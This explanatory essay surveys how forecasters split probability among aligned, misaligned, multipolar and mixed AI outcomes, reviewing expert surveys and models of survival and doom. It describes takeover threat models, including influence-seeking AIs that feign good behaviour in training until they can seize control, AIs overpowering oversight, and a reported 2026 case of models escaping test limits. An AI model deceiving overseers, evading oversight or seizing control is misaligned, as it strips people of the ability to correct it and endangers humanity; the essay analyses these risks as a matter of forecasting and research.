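# How researchers divide probability among aligned, misaligned and mixed outcomes of advanced AI

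## What an outcome split is and why anyone needs one

The AI transition is the period in which a civilization builds AI that can replace the civilization's own labour and judgement. By the end of it, the civilization's long-run future is mostly settled. People who study the transition disagree about how it will end. An outcome split expresses one view as a set of probabilities for the possible endings, adding up to 100%.

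Most published figures are simpler than that. They give a single probability of disaster, usually of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of the future's potential. A figure of 20% doesn't describe the other 80%, in which AI might serve everyone, serve one government, or share the planet with many rival powers. The 20% also combines different kinds of disaster. A machine takeover and a permanent human tyranny maintained by obedient machines can both count as existential catastrophes, but they would need quite different remedies.

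People who divide the future into possible outcomes tend to list four. In an aligned outcome, AI pursues what its makers, or their civilization, would want on reflection. In a misaligned takeover, AI systems that do not share their makers' values gain lasting control of the future. In a multipolar outcome, several powers, human or AI, share control after the transition and none dominates. In a mixed outcome, also called partially aligned, the original civilization's values shape only part of the future.

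Alignment here is relative to an AI's makers. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* defines misaligned AI as AI whose values are very different from what the species that first created it intended. Aliens who build AI that serves alien goals therefore have aligned AI, even if humans would dislike the result, so the terms can be used for any planet. But an AI could be perfectly loyal to the dozen people who run the project and indifferent to the rest of their species, and a split has to state whether that counts as aligned.

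### Two questions in one list

The four endings differ along two dimensions. "Aligned", "mixed" and "misaligned" describe whose values steer the future, while "multipolar" describes how many powers hold control. The opposite of multipolar is a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) introduces that term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. The definition doesn't specify the agency's goals, so either a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton.

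Suppose five misaligned AIs divide the galaxy among themselves. This is both a misaligned takeover and a multipolar outcome, and the four-way list has no rule for classifying it. The essay *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* has the same problem with its three categories, which are unipolar, multipolar and existential catastrophe. It notes in a footnote that a superintelligence could produce a unipolar or multipolar world after destroying or disempowering humanity, and it classifies all such worlds as existential catastrophes.

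Other work separates the number of powers from the question of whose values steer the future. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a scenario study from the European think tank CFG, crosses the number of powers with the speed of AI progress. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask only whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, and leave safety as a further question. Crossing the number of powers with whose values steer the future gives six combinations.

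| | Aligned | Mixed | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One power** | Bostrom's friendly superintelligence, too strong for any rival to thwart | Finnveden's AI that has taken control but leaves humanity a utopia the size of the solar system | The secret national project in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* that cuts corners on safety and produces a superintelligence that kills or disempowers everyone |
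| **Many powers** | The rival nations in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* that stay level until they reach a treaty, which verifiably compliant superintelligences then enforce | Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's large population of superintelligences, a tenth of them aligned | Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's long war among superintelligences, with humanity as a civilian casualty |

Several of these placements are debatable. The solar-system utopia is in the mixed column because human values shape part of the outcome, but the AI has plainly taken over, and one solar system is a minute part of what a spacefaring civilization could reach. A forecaster who judges by who is in charge will call it a misaligned takeover, while one who judges by how well people live may call it a success. The war belongs in the misaligned column only if the AIs left in control hold none of humanity's values,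 and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that such a war could happen even if many of the combatants are aligned.

The treaty world raises a different problem, which is what to count. Under Bostrom's broad definition, even a single self-enforcing moral code adopted everywhere would be a singleton if it coordinated the whole world's behaviour well enough. A permanent treaty with superintelligent enforcers might well qualify too. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* lists one story as multipolar even though the nuclear states in it pool their research in one datacenter complex and build one superintelligence to please all their governments. The essay counts nations, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count superintelligences, and Bostrom counts agencies at the top level, so two forecasters could picture the same world in every detail and put it in different rows.

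The rows and columns also interact. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, the result is a 10% chance of an aligned outcome and a 90% chance of a misaligned one. If fifty survive, and each one's alignment is independent of the rest, the chance that all fifty are misaligned is 0.9 to the fiftieth power, or about 0.5%. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to mixed outcomes. So the same success rate at alignment gives two completely different splits, depending only on how many powers there are. (Independence is doing a lot of work in that sum. If the fifty AIs came out of similar training and tend to fail together, the split slides back towards 10 and 90.)

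Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with many AIs, because aligned AIs could speak up for humanity and because humanity could gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states often do. They grant that persistent war among the AIs could reverse this preference.

### What makes a split proper

In a proper split, the outcomes don't overlap, they cover every case, and their probabilities sum to 100%. Forecasters often include an "other" outcome for whatever the named scenarios miss. The grid above needs one too, since a civilization might never build such AI or might destroy itself first.

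*The Polarity Problem* contains a clean example of an outcome split. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race in which the first powerful AI tries to disable the second before the second can defend itself. The result depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how long a defence takes, and how far the second AI lags behind the first. The attack succeeds if the attack time is shorter than the lag plus the defence time. Ignoring exact ties, these three times can be ordered by size in only six ways, so exactly one of the six orders must hold. For someone who expects a lag of months and attacks and defences that take days, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.04, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01 for the six orders, which sum to 1.

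In four of the six orders, with a total probability of 0.92, the attack is shorter than the lag or the defence, and the first AI is certain to win. In the other two, with a total probability of 0.08, the attack is longer than either but may still be shorter than both combined, so the first AI could still win. The model therefore gives 0.92 as a lower bound on the probability of a unipolar outcome. These inputs are illustrative, not a forecast, but they show that the cells of a proper split can be added together to give a meaningful total.

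Splits about the real future are rarely so simple. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives a 2/3 chance that the leading project tries for a unipolar outcome and a 1/4 chance that such an attempt avoids existential catastrophe, which multiply to 1/6, or about 17%. It gives a 1/3 chance of an attempt at a multipolar outcome and a 3/4 chance that this avoids catastrophe, which multiply to 25%. Catastrophe gets the remaining 58% or so. The three figures sum to 100%, and the footnote's rule for classifying outcomes keeps the categories from overlapping.

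Working backwards, we can attribute about 50 of the 58 points to failed attempts at dominance and about 8 to failed attempts at sharing power. This split shows how the catastrophe began but not whether one AI or many holds control afterwards, so we can't use it to fill in the two misaligned cells of the grid.

Forecasts can also differ in the period they cover. The essay calls a world multipolar if no nation gains a decisive advantage until at least the end of the 21st century. Bostrom asked about the eventual fate of Earth-originating life, and thought in 2005 that it would more likely than not form a singleton. A world that stays divided until 2300 and then unites would count as multipolar under the essay's definition but as a singleton under Bostrom's.

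Then there is the matter of what a split takes for granted. A conditional split assumes that some event has happened, for example that AI has already caused an existential catastrophe, and divides up only the cases where it has. An unconditional split makes no such assumption. With invented numbers:

- Conditional: if AI causes an existential catastrophe, the chance that a single misaligned AI ends up in control is 70%.
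- Unconditional: if the chance of such a catastrophe is 20%, the chance of reaching that outcome by way of it is 0.20 × 0.70 = 14%.

Someone who accepts the conditional estimate of 70% but puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% ends up at 56% overall. Quoting the 70% without its "if" turns a claim about how disasters go into a claim about how likely they are. The condition is often easy to miss. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein pose the polarity problem on the assumption that at least one strategic, power-seeking AI already exists. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives probabilities of 17%, 25% and 58%, which add up to 100% without including a world that never builds superintelligence. The essay mentions that possibility but dismisses it as very unlikely.

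### Cooperation without contact

One group of researchers wants an outcome split for a less obvious reason. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot interact, each acting on a model of what the other would do. A simpler relative of it needs only that the agents think alike. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, explains it with a game adapted from the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people choose separately; cooperating adds $2 to everyone else's winnings, and defecting adds $5 to one's own. Defecting pays more whatever the others do, yet if all defect each gets $5, and if all cooperate each gets $38. If the players reason alike, a player's own choice is evidence of what the others will choose, and Oesterheld takes that as grounds to cooperate. Causal decision theorists reply that the choice changes nothing the other nineteen do.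 (Hofstadter tried a version on friends and colleagues, and fourteen of the twenty defected.)

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) extends this reasoning to the whole universe. If the universe is big enough, it contains many agents who face similar choices and think about them in similar ways. Choosing to benefit distant agents' values is then evidence that similar agents elsewhere do the same. Oesterheld called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality. CLR's *Overview*, a reading list from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the newer name and says that ECL is not currently one of the center's priorities, though some of the research took place there.

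Anyone who wants to cooperate in this way has to guess what the distant agents want. Oesterheld looks for clues in biological and cultural evolution, which might favour some values on many planets. But Oesterheld also says that most potential partners could be AIs or uploaded minds, and that an AI's values may differ from its makers' because specifying goals for a machine is hard. If misaligned AI ran nine civilizations in ten, the study of evolution would be a reasonable guide to the values of only one civilization in ten.

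The share also affects how much cooperation to expect in return. Finnveden argues that evolved aliens probably have minds more like human minds than misaligned AIs do, and face decisions more like those humans face. If so, a human choice is better evidence about what evolved aliens will do than about what misaligned AIs will do, which weakens the case for cooperating with misaligned AIs. A universe full of misaligned AIs might therefore contain few that would cooperate in return.

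Bostrom (2024), in the draft manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, considers what the "cosmic host" in such a universe would want from a newcomer. The host is whatever being or set of beings has preferences that dominate at the largest scale. Suppose it consists mostly of AIs that came out of failed alignment. If such failures generally lead to the same goal, the host may well prefer that humanity fail at alignment too, since that would add another AI with the goal its members already have. If failures lead to several competing goals that all require a lot of resources, the host may prefer that humanity succeed, because human values look fairly easy to satisfy. Bostrom thinks people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. So a cooperator needs to know how far misaligned civilizations agree with each other as well as how common they are, and the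 grid puts them all in one column.

The number of powers also matters. "One power" describes a single civilization, and Bostrom notes that the universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect each other. Each would be able to solve coordination problems across its own territory. A singleton could presumably keep its side of a bargain everywhere it rules, whereas rival powers might use up the same resources racing each other to colonize space.

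None of these arguments gives the share itself. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden bases a calculation on the assumption that civilizations under misaligned AI do not greatly outnumber those with evolved values, but presents this as a judgement, not a finding. Nobody has observed another civilization go through an AI transition. We have only people's opinions about Earth, which are credences, or degrees of belief in a single event, while the cooperator needs a frequency among civilizations. We therefore need to find out how people have divided the odds for this planet and whether their answers are evidence about any other.

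## Splits of the ways to fail and the ways to survive

Some researchers have divided probability only among kinds of AI disaster, and others only among ways of avoiding one. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) looked at kinds of disaster in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In August 2020 they sent an online questionnaire to 135 people working on AI safety or governance, at places like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy, and 75 replied. That was more than two years before ChatGPT, so the answers show what specialists believed then and are a poor guide to what the same people would say today.

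Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then give a probability to each of five accounts of how it happened and to an "other" option. Two of the five accounts come from *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

- "Superintelligence": one AI with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future ends up containing very little of what people value.
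- Influence-seeking AIs (Christiano's part 2): training favours AIs that perform well, and an AI that wants influence for its own purposes has every reason to perform well while humans can still switch it off. Many such AIs play along until they no longer have to. Humanity then dies out or permanently loses all influence over the future.
- Easy-to-measure goals (Christiano's part 1): AIs pursue what is easy to count instead of what people care about, for instance fewer reported crimes instead of fewer crimes. Humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
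- War: humans fight a war that ends in existential catastrophe, and that would not have ended that way without AI.
- Misuse: somebody deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside a war of that sort. Terrorists might design a weapon with it, or a dictatorship might use it to crush dissent for good.

The five scenarios received similar probabilities, with medians between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The means were higher, between 15% and 18% for the five scenarios and 25% for "other".

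The medians add up to somewhere between 70% and 82.5%, which looks like a mistake but isn't. A median is the middle answer, and it takes no account of how extreme the others are. Suppose three people divide 100% among three scenarios, and each puts 80% on a different favourite and 10% on each of the other two. The median for every scenario is 10%, so the medians add up to 30%, although each person's own answers add up to 100%. The means are 33.3% each and do add up to 100%. (Even the survey's means could miss 100% by a little. Clarke asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so each average covers a slightly different group.)

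Respondents disagreed about which scenarios were likely, even though the medians were similar. Nearly everyone (96%) gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, and 64% gave 10% or less to at least three. Yet every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%, and the average distance from the mean was 13 percentage points. That distance would have been about 28 points if the respondents had formed six equal camps, each certain of a different option. Respondents also had little confidence in their own numbers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answering at random) to 6 (as sure as the odds for a fair die).

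Respondents' jobs explained a little of the disagreement. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, respondents in government and policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, and technical researchers more about AI that pursues the wrong goal. The difference was on the order of 10% versus 15%.

Three of the five scenarios involve misaligned AI taking control of the future, and the median respondent gave those three a total of 50%. Adding the three separate medians would give at most 37.5%, for the same reason as before. At least a few people used "other" for variations on these three, so 50% is probably a bit low for takeover as a whole. 69% said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues caution that these respondents may have still found a sudden leap in AI ability just as plausible,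 but decided that some other disaster would probably happen first.

The split is conditional on a catastrophe, so it doesn't cover good outcomes. The unpublished full version also included a question about the overall risk, and Astral Codex Ten gives the median answer as about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. Multiplying that 10% by the 50% for takeover gives roughly 5%, since a product of medians isn't the median of the products. The remaining 90% is not broken down into different outcomes.

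Even the catastrophes don't match a misaligned takeover very well. The easy-to-measure scenario requires humanity to lose only some influence, so the outcome is mixed if people keep a substantial share.

The definition of catastrophe was also broad in that it covered any existential catastrophe humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. In the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a reader pointed out that this includes a nuclear war in 2050 in a world that never built advanced AI, if an aligned AI would have prevented the war. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have told respondents so. They doubted that many respondents had thought of them, though one remembered being unsure whether to count them. Another reader complained that the question combined the danger of too much AI with the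 danger of too little, which call for different remedies. Clarke and colleagues answered that they were asking what would go wrong, not what to do about it. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the category is of little use for dividing outcomes between aligned and misaligned AI, because it includes worlds without advanced AI.

### One AI or many, fast or slow

The survey's takeover scenarios also differ in both the number of AIs and how quickly their abilities grow. "Superintelligence" has one AI and a sudden jump in ability, while both of Christiano's scenarios have many AIs and a gradual rise. Respondents who expected a gradual rise with a single winner, or a sudden jump with several, had no good option except "other", though writers on AI risk have described both combinations.

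| | Sudden jump in ability | Gradual rise |
|---|---|---|
| **One AI** | "Superintelligence": a single system outgrows everyone in a world much like today's | One AI among many buys more computing power, pulls ahead and defeats the rest |
| **Many AIs** | "Flash economy": several AIs become superintelligent within months and divide the Earth and the space above it into sectors | Both parts of *What failure looks like*; "Production Web", in which AIs trained to maximise output run the economy |

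Moving along a row mainly changes the speed. "Flash economy" and "Production Web", both by the researcher Andrew Critch, follow much the same course. AIs run industry to produce as much as possible, and eventually use up things that humans need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen. The slower version leaves more time for regulation or better alignment to stop it. The slow climb to a single winner that Daniel Kokotajlo described ends much like "Superintelligence", but starts from a world already full of capable AIs. An outcome split can ignore these differences in speed. Moving down a column changes the number of powers, which puts a future in a different row of the outcome grid.

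The gradual stories with many AIs differ in the AIs' goals. In the easy-to-measure story, the goals are crude versions of human ones. There is perhaps an even chance that these AIs leave some humans alone, though mostly without power, because killing everyone would show up in the figures they are trying to improve. The AIs in "Production Web" care about output and not at all about human approval. The influence-seekers' goals arose by accident in training, and they can take over soonest because they don't need to keep anything looking good for humans.

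Faster progress should still make a single winner more likely, though nobody knows by how much, or how large a lead is enough. If AI packed a century of today's progress into one year, a project one year ahead would in effect be a century ahead, and could probably dominate. But if everything else sped up equally, getting one year ahead would be as hard as getting a century ahead is now. The truth is presumably in between, because AI would probably speed up invention more than it sped up the spread of inventions, which depends partly on human institutions.

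The survey is therefore a poor source for the chance of a singleton. Its figure for "Superintelligence" leaves out both slow takeovers by one AI and the human dictatorships that respondents would have put under misuse.

### Four ways to survive

The opposite method is to list the ways humanity could survive. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start with an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise is false. The paper describes two ways each premise could be false and calls these four possibilities survival stories.

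In a technical plateau, the science is too hard and nobody ever builds an AI that could threaten humanity. Cappelen and colleagues are doubtful, because AIs could help to improve other AIs, and because millions of AIs of roughly human ability, running much of the economy and the weapons, might be able to threaten humanity without superintelligence. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. The ban would have to hold everywhere for thousands of years, while any country could gain by breaking it.

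In the other two stories, AI becomes extremely powerful. In the alignment story, its goals keep it from destroying humanity. Alignment is harder if AIs and humans compete for resources, or if humans plan to keep AIs under control and the AIs object. In the oversight story, some AIs have the goal of destroying humanity, but humans reliably detect and disable them.

Oversight is more likely to fail the longer it has to last. Any safeguard can fail, whether it is a shutdown switch or a human supervisor, and Cappelen and colleagues measure survival over a few thousand years. A hypothetical yearly risk of one in a thousand would leave only about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 years. Better safety technology could lower the yearly risk, but each new AI capability could raise it again before the safety technology catches up.

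Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins. Heads on any toss saves humanity and ends the game, tails means tossing the next coin, and four tails mean destruction. Writing T, C, A and O for technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight, and reading the bar as "given that":

P(doom) = P(T fails) × P(C fails | T fails) × P(A fails | T and C fail) × P(O fails | T, C and A fail)

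One of their imaginary forecasters, an "alignment fan", gives the four stories chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, each assuming the earlier ones have failed. The chance of doom is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. The same inputs also give the probability of each way to survive.

| | Chance that things get this far | Chance the story then succeeds | Share of all futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 100% | 10% | 10% |
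| Cultural plateau | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Alignment | 72% | 50% | 36% |
| Oversight | 36% | 40% | 14.4% |
| Destruction | 21.6% | | 21.6% |

The last column adds up to 100%, so this is a proper outcome split, although Cappelen and colleagues report only the bottom line. That line moves a long way when the inputs change. A forecaster who gives every story a 10% chance gets 65.6% for doom, one who gives every story 50% gets 6.25%, and one who gives every story 90% gets 0.01%. Someone who hesitates between 5% and 25% for each story ends up anywhere from about 32% to 81%. (The paper has 24% for the lower end, which would need a 30% chance for each story.)

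Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so. Someone who gives the two plateaus 80% between them still leaves 20% for futures with powerful AI, and needs to be 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work in those futures to bring the risk down to 5%. The arithmetic is right, but it only shows what an optimist has to believe. Whether 75% is too confident depends on how strong the objections to alignment and oversight are.

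The 36% in the table covers some misaligned takeovers and mixed outcomes as well as aligned ones, because Cappelen and colleagues define survival broadly. They count extinction as destruction, along with a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years or a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices, but they don't count merely losing political control to AI. Their alignment story can therefore include AIs that take over the Earth and are indifferent to the humans who escape to other planets. It can even include AIs that humans worship as gods, though Cappelen and colleagues concede in a footnote that this may not fully count as survival. The AIs in these cases needn't have the goals their makers intended.

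The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh objected that humanity could also survive in lasting misery. In their reply to critics (2025), Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves this out but doubt it is likely. They argue that AIs willing to reduce humans to subsistence to get resources would probably be willing to push them below it.

### Failures that come together

Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to each story as structurally independent of those to the others, but Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the stories themselves depend on one another. This dependence makes the factors harder to estimate, though the formula still holds because each factor already assumes that the earlier stories have failed. People who think about each story separately will tend to be too optimistic about the later ones.

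Someone with no information who gives each story a 50% chance gets a 6.25% chance of doom. But some of the most promising ways to oversee a powerful AI use other AIs that must themselves be aligned, so these methods fail if alignment fails. Grossi divides oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and treats the two as equally likely to be what works. Once alignment has failed, only the second group remains, so oversight's chance of success drops from 50% to 25% and the chance of doom becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%. (This is an increase of a half, though Grossi calls it roughly a third.) Banning the research is also a crude way to stop dangerous AIs. Counting it as another kind of oversight, which is unavailable once the ban has failed, raises the figure to 10.4%.

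I wouldn't put much weight on those exact numbers.

These figures depend on how many kinds of oversight there are and on treating each kind as equally likely, a rule that Grossi admits is controversial. Someone who listed ten kinds, only one of which needed aligned AI, would lower the chance that oversight succeeds from 50% to just 45% and get about 6.9% for doom. The direction of the change is therefore more convincing than its size. Cappelen and colleagues themselves note that a strategic conflict between AIs and humans would make both alignment and oversight harder.

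Pursuing one way to survive can also undermine another. Grossi suggests that after nuclear accidents such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, research funding dried up, leaving the world with older, less safe reactors than it might have had. A ban on AI research that eventually broke down could similarly leave humans with outdated methods of control just when a powerful AI arrived. Successful oversight can also prevent a ban. In a scenario from Cappelen and colleagues, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030, and because nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans anything. In 2040 a stronger AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. A forecaster estimating the probability that oversight succeeds therefore needs to know why there was no lasting ban and whether anyone tried for one.

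### Stories missing from the list

The formula also allows for only four ways to survive. Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, describes another, in which many superhuman AIs exist, perhaps all of them misaligned, and humanity survives because whenever one tries to take control, the others stop it. *AI Survival Stories* treats a stalemate like this as an extreme case of oversight, although nobody is overseeing the AIs in any ordinary sense. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues are willing to add multipolar survival as a fifth story. If all the AIs are misaligned and jointly hold control, the outcome is a multipolar misaligned takeover that humanity survives.

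Dung argues that a list of survival stories will probably miss some, which makes doom look too likely, so the resulting estimate is an upper bound on the probability of doom. A list of ways to be destroyed gives a lower bound, because it will probably miss some too. Dung recommends using both methods. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

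Adding an "other survival stories" option, as Cappelen and colleagues suggest, doesn't solve the problem. Grossi shows why with the forecaster who gives everything 50%. One extra story halves the chance of doom to 3.125%, but if that option contains four separate stories, the chance falls to 0.39%. Nobody can say which figure is closer without knowing how many unknown stories there are. The respondents in 2020 had a similar difficulty with their "other" option, which got the highest median although most of the scenarios they had in mind had no public write-up.

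Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. You might list illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter as reasons the friend would stay away. The list could miss something, but it would be odd if the real reason was usually missing from it. The comparison is less reassuring than they suggest, because people know from experience why friends miss parties, and nobody has similar experience of civilizations surviving extremely powerful AI.

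Using both bounds also requires the two methods to estimate the probability of the same event. *Threat Model Literature Review* describes a well-known estimate that multiplies the probabilities of six claims to get a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070, and treats it as a lower bound. But an existential catastrophe can include a future in which people live comfortably and have permanently lost control, which Cappelen and colleagues count as survival. The 5% is therefore not a lower bound on the chance that humanity fails to survive in their sense.

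The same mismatch makes the two splits hard to combine. In 2020, the median respondent assigned half of the probability of disaster to AI takeover. That share doesn't transfer directly to the alignment fan's 21.6%, because the respondents were dividing a different set of disasters, which included a partial loss of influence to AIs with easy-to-measure goals. Many futures of that sort would be in the survival rows of the alignment fan's table.

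## Surveys of how likely a bad outcome is overall

The specialists surveyed in August 2020 had to assume a catastrophe and divide the probability among different scenarios. Most pollsters ask the simpler question of how likely a catastrophe is.

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine people agreed to publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

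The question doesn't mention AI, so an engineered plague or a nuclear war would also count. AI presumably accounts for most of the 25% in a group like this one, but one respondent attributed most of their probability to indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization.

Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One did not count any future in which humans' considered preferences keep a major influence, even if present-day humans are no longer around. Another did not count a deliberate handover to a successor species that keeps many human values. A third put extinction below 10% and thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that such a future might not be bad. So a world of AIs with human values and no humans would count as extinction under the question's literal wording, but the first respondent would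 not consider it a disaster.

The 25% therefore covers both misaligned cells of the outcome grid, an unknown part of the mixed column, and disasters without advanced AI, which the grid leaves out. It may also cover human tyranny. When the organisers asked where the field should put its resources, 43 of the 59 wanted more to go to AI-enabled takeover by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state. Opinion leaned very slightly towards putting fewer resources into misaligned AI takeover. These answers show which risks people thought were neglected rather than how likely they thought them, but those concerned about human takeover probably included it in their totals.

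### Losing control and losing lives

Some forecasters give very different probabilities to loss of control and to extinction, so it is awkward to combine the two in one number. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) polled 111 US national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July, most of them current or former government officials. Their median probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Only 26% gave a probability of 10% or more to an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050. A majority put the probability of AI-driven extinction within 50 years below 1%.

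Part of the gap arises because "outside human control" is vague. In July and August 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had escaped the limits of tests and acted against real systems. One respondent might count an episode like that, which ends when somebody shuts the model down, while another might mean a permanent transfer of power, which is the only one of the two that counts as a misaligned outcome.

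Defining a bad outcome by the number of deaths avoids this vagueness, but leaves out bad outcomes that don't kill many people. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly polls AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panelists estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work.

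| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each figure is conditional on its scenario. Someone who gave rapid progress a 25% chance and treated every other case as slow would get an overall probability of 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%, by 2100.

LEAP's 10% could be higher or lower than the probability of a misaligned outcome, because it doesn't measure the chance of a takeover. It arguably includes a case where terrorists kill a tenth of humanity with a germ that an obedient AI designed for them, even if the survivors could rebuild, but it excludes a takeover that kills hardly anyone.

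The panel's median expert also gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Such an accident would be serious but would not settle the long-run future. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of today's eight largest democracies become authoritarian by 2040. This is the closest LEAP forecast to a probability of human tyranny, though a country that loses its democracy by 2040 could regain it by 2060.

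LEAP's death threshold closely follows one from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its organisers, as the economist Ezra Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, split existential catastrophe into two measures. One was human extinction, and the other was the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, list these medians from the tournament:

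- superforecasters: 0.38%
- nuclear and biological risk experts: 2%
- AI experts: 3%
- general existential risk experts: 4.75%

On the wider measure, the median estimate was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among domain experts. Four years later, LEAP's median expert gave a similar figure of 10%, assuming rapid progress. The two expert panels were different, and the earlier one made no assumption about the speed of progress.

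The tournament's extinction figures exclude every takeover that leaves people alive. A follow-up project asked 22 forecasters, some worried about AI and some not, for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. Besides extinction, this included any catastrophe that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. That definition is broader, but it still excludes most takeovers that people survive. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%.

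One reader objected that the AIs in a typical takeover would run a booming economy and might well keep some humans alive, so the takeover wouldn't count as an existential catastrophe under the project's definition. The organisers replied that they had wanted a broader definition but had struggled to find workable criteria for a dystopia with no way out. As a check, they also asked how likely it was that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100. The worried group's median was 32%, well above their 20% for existential catastrophe, so at least some of them seem to have pictured mass death that would not meet the definition.

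### What the same panel expects to go right

LEAP's tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, was about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. American life expectancy is forecast to reach 95 by 2100 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. Advanced economies are forecast to grow by 5% a year in 2050 with rapid progress, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. Yet forecasters think life satisfaction will barely change at either speed. The world average was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 are around 5.5 or 5.6.

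These forecasts are best guesses about quantities and don't give a probability for a good outcome as a whole, so they don't describe the 90% of futures that Wave 9 leaves over. A forecaster who sees a 10% chance of mass death by 2100 can still give 95 as the median life expectancy for that year, because the median is the middle of the distribution and the disaster is in the tail. The forecasts also don't specify whose values steer the future, so a cure for malaria would be consistent with AIs having quietly taken charge.

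The eighth wave, in April and May, came closer to measuring expectations of the overall outcome. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, as did 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public. These figures are shares of people, not probabilities. If every expert thought a good result was 60% likely, all of them might choose "positive", and the share would be 100%.

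### A scale from extremely good to extremely bad

The main source of probabilities for the full range of outcomes, from best to worst, is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues. It asked them to assume that there will at some point be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity: extremely good (for instance, rapid growth in human flourishing), on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for instance, human extinction).

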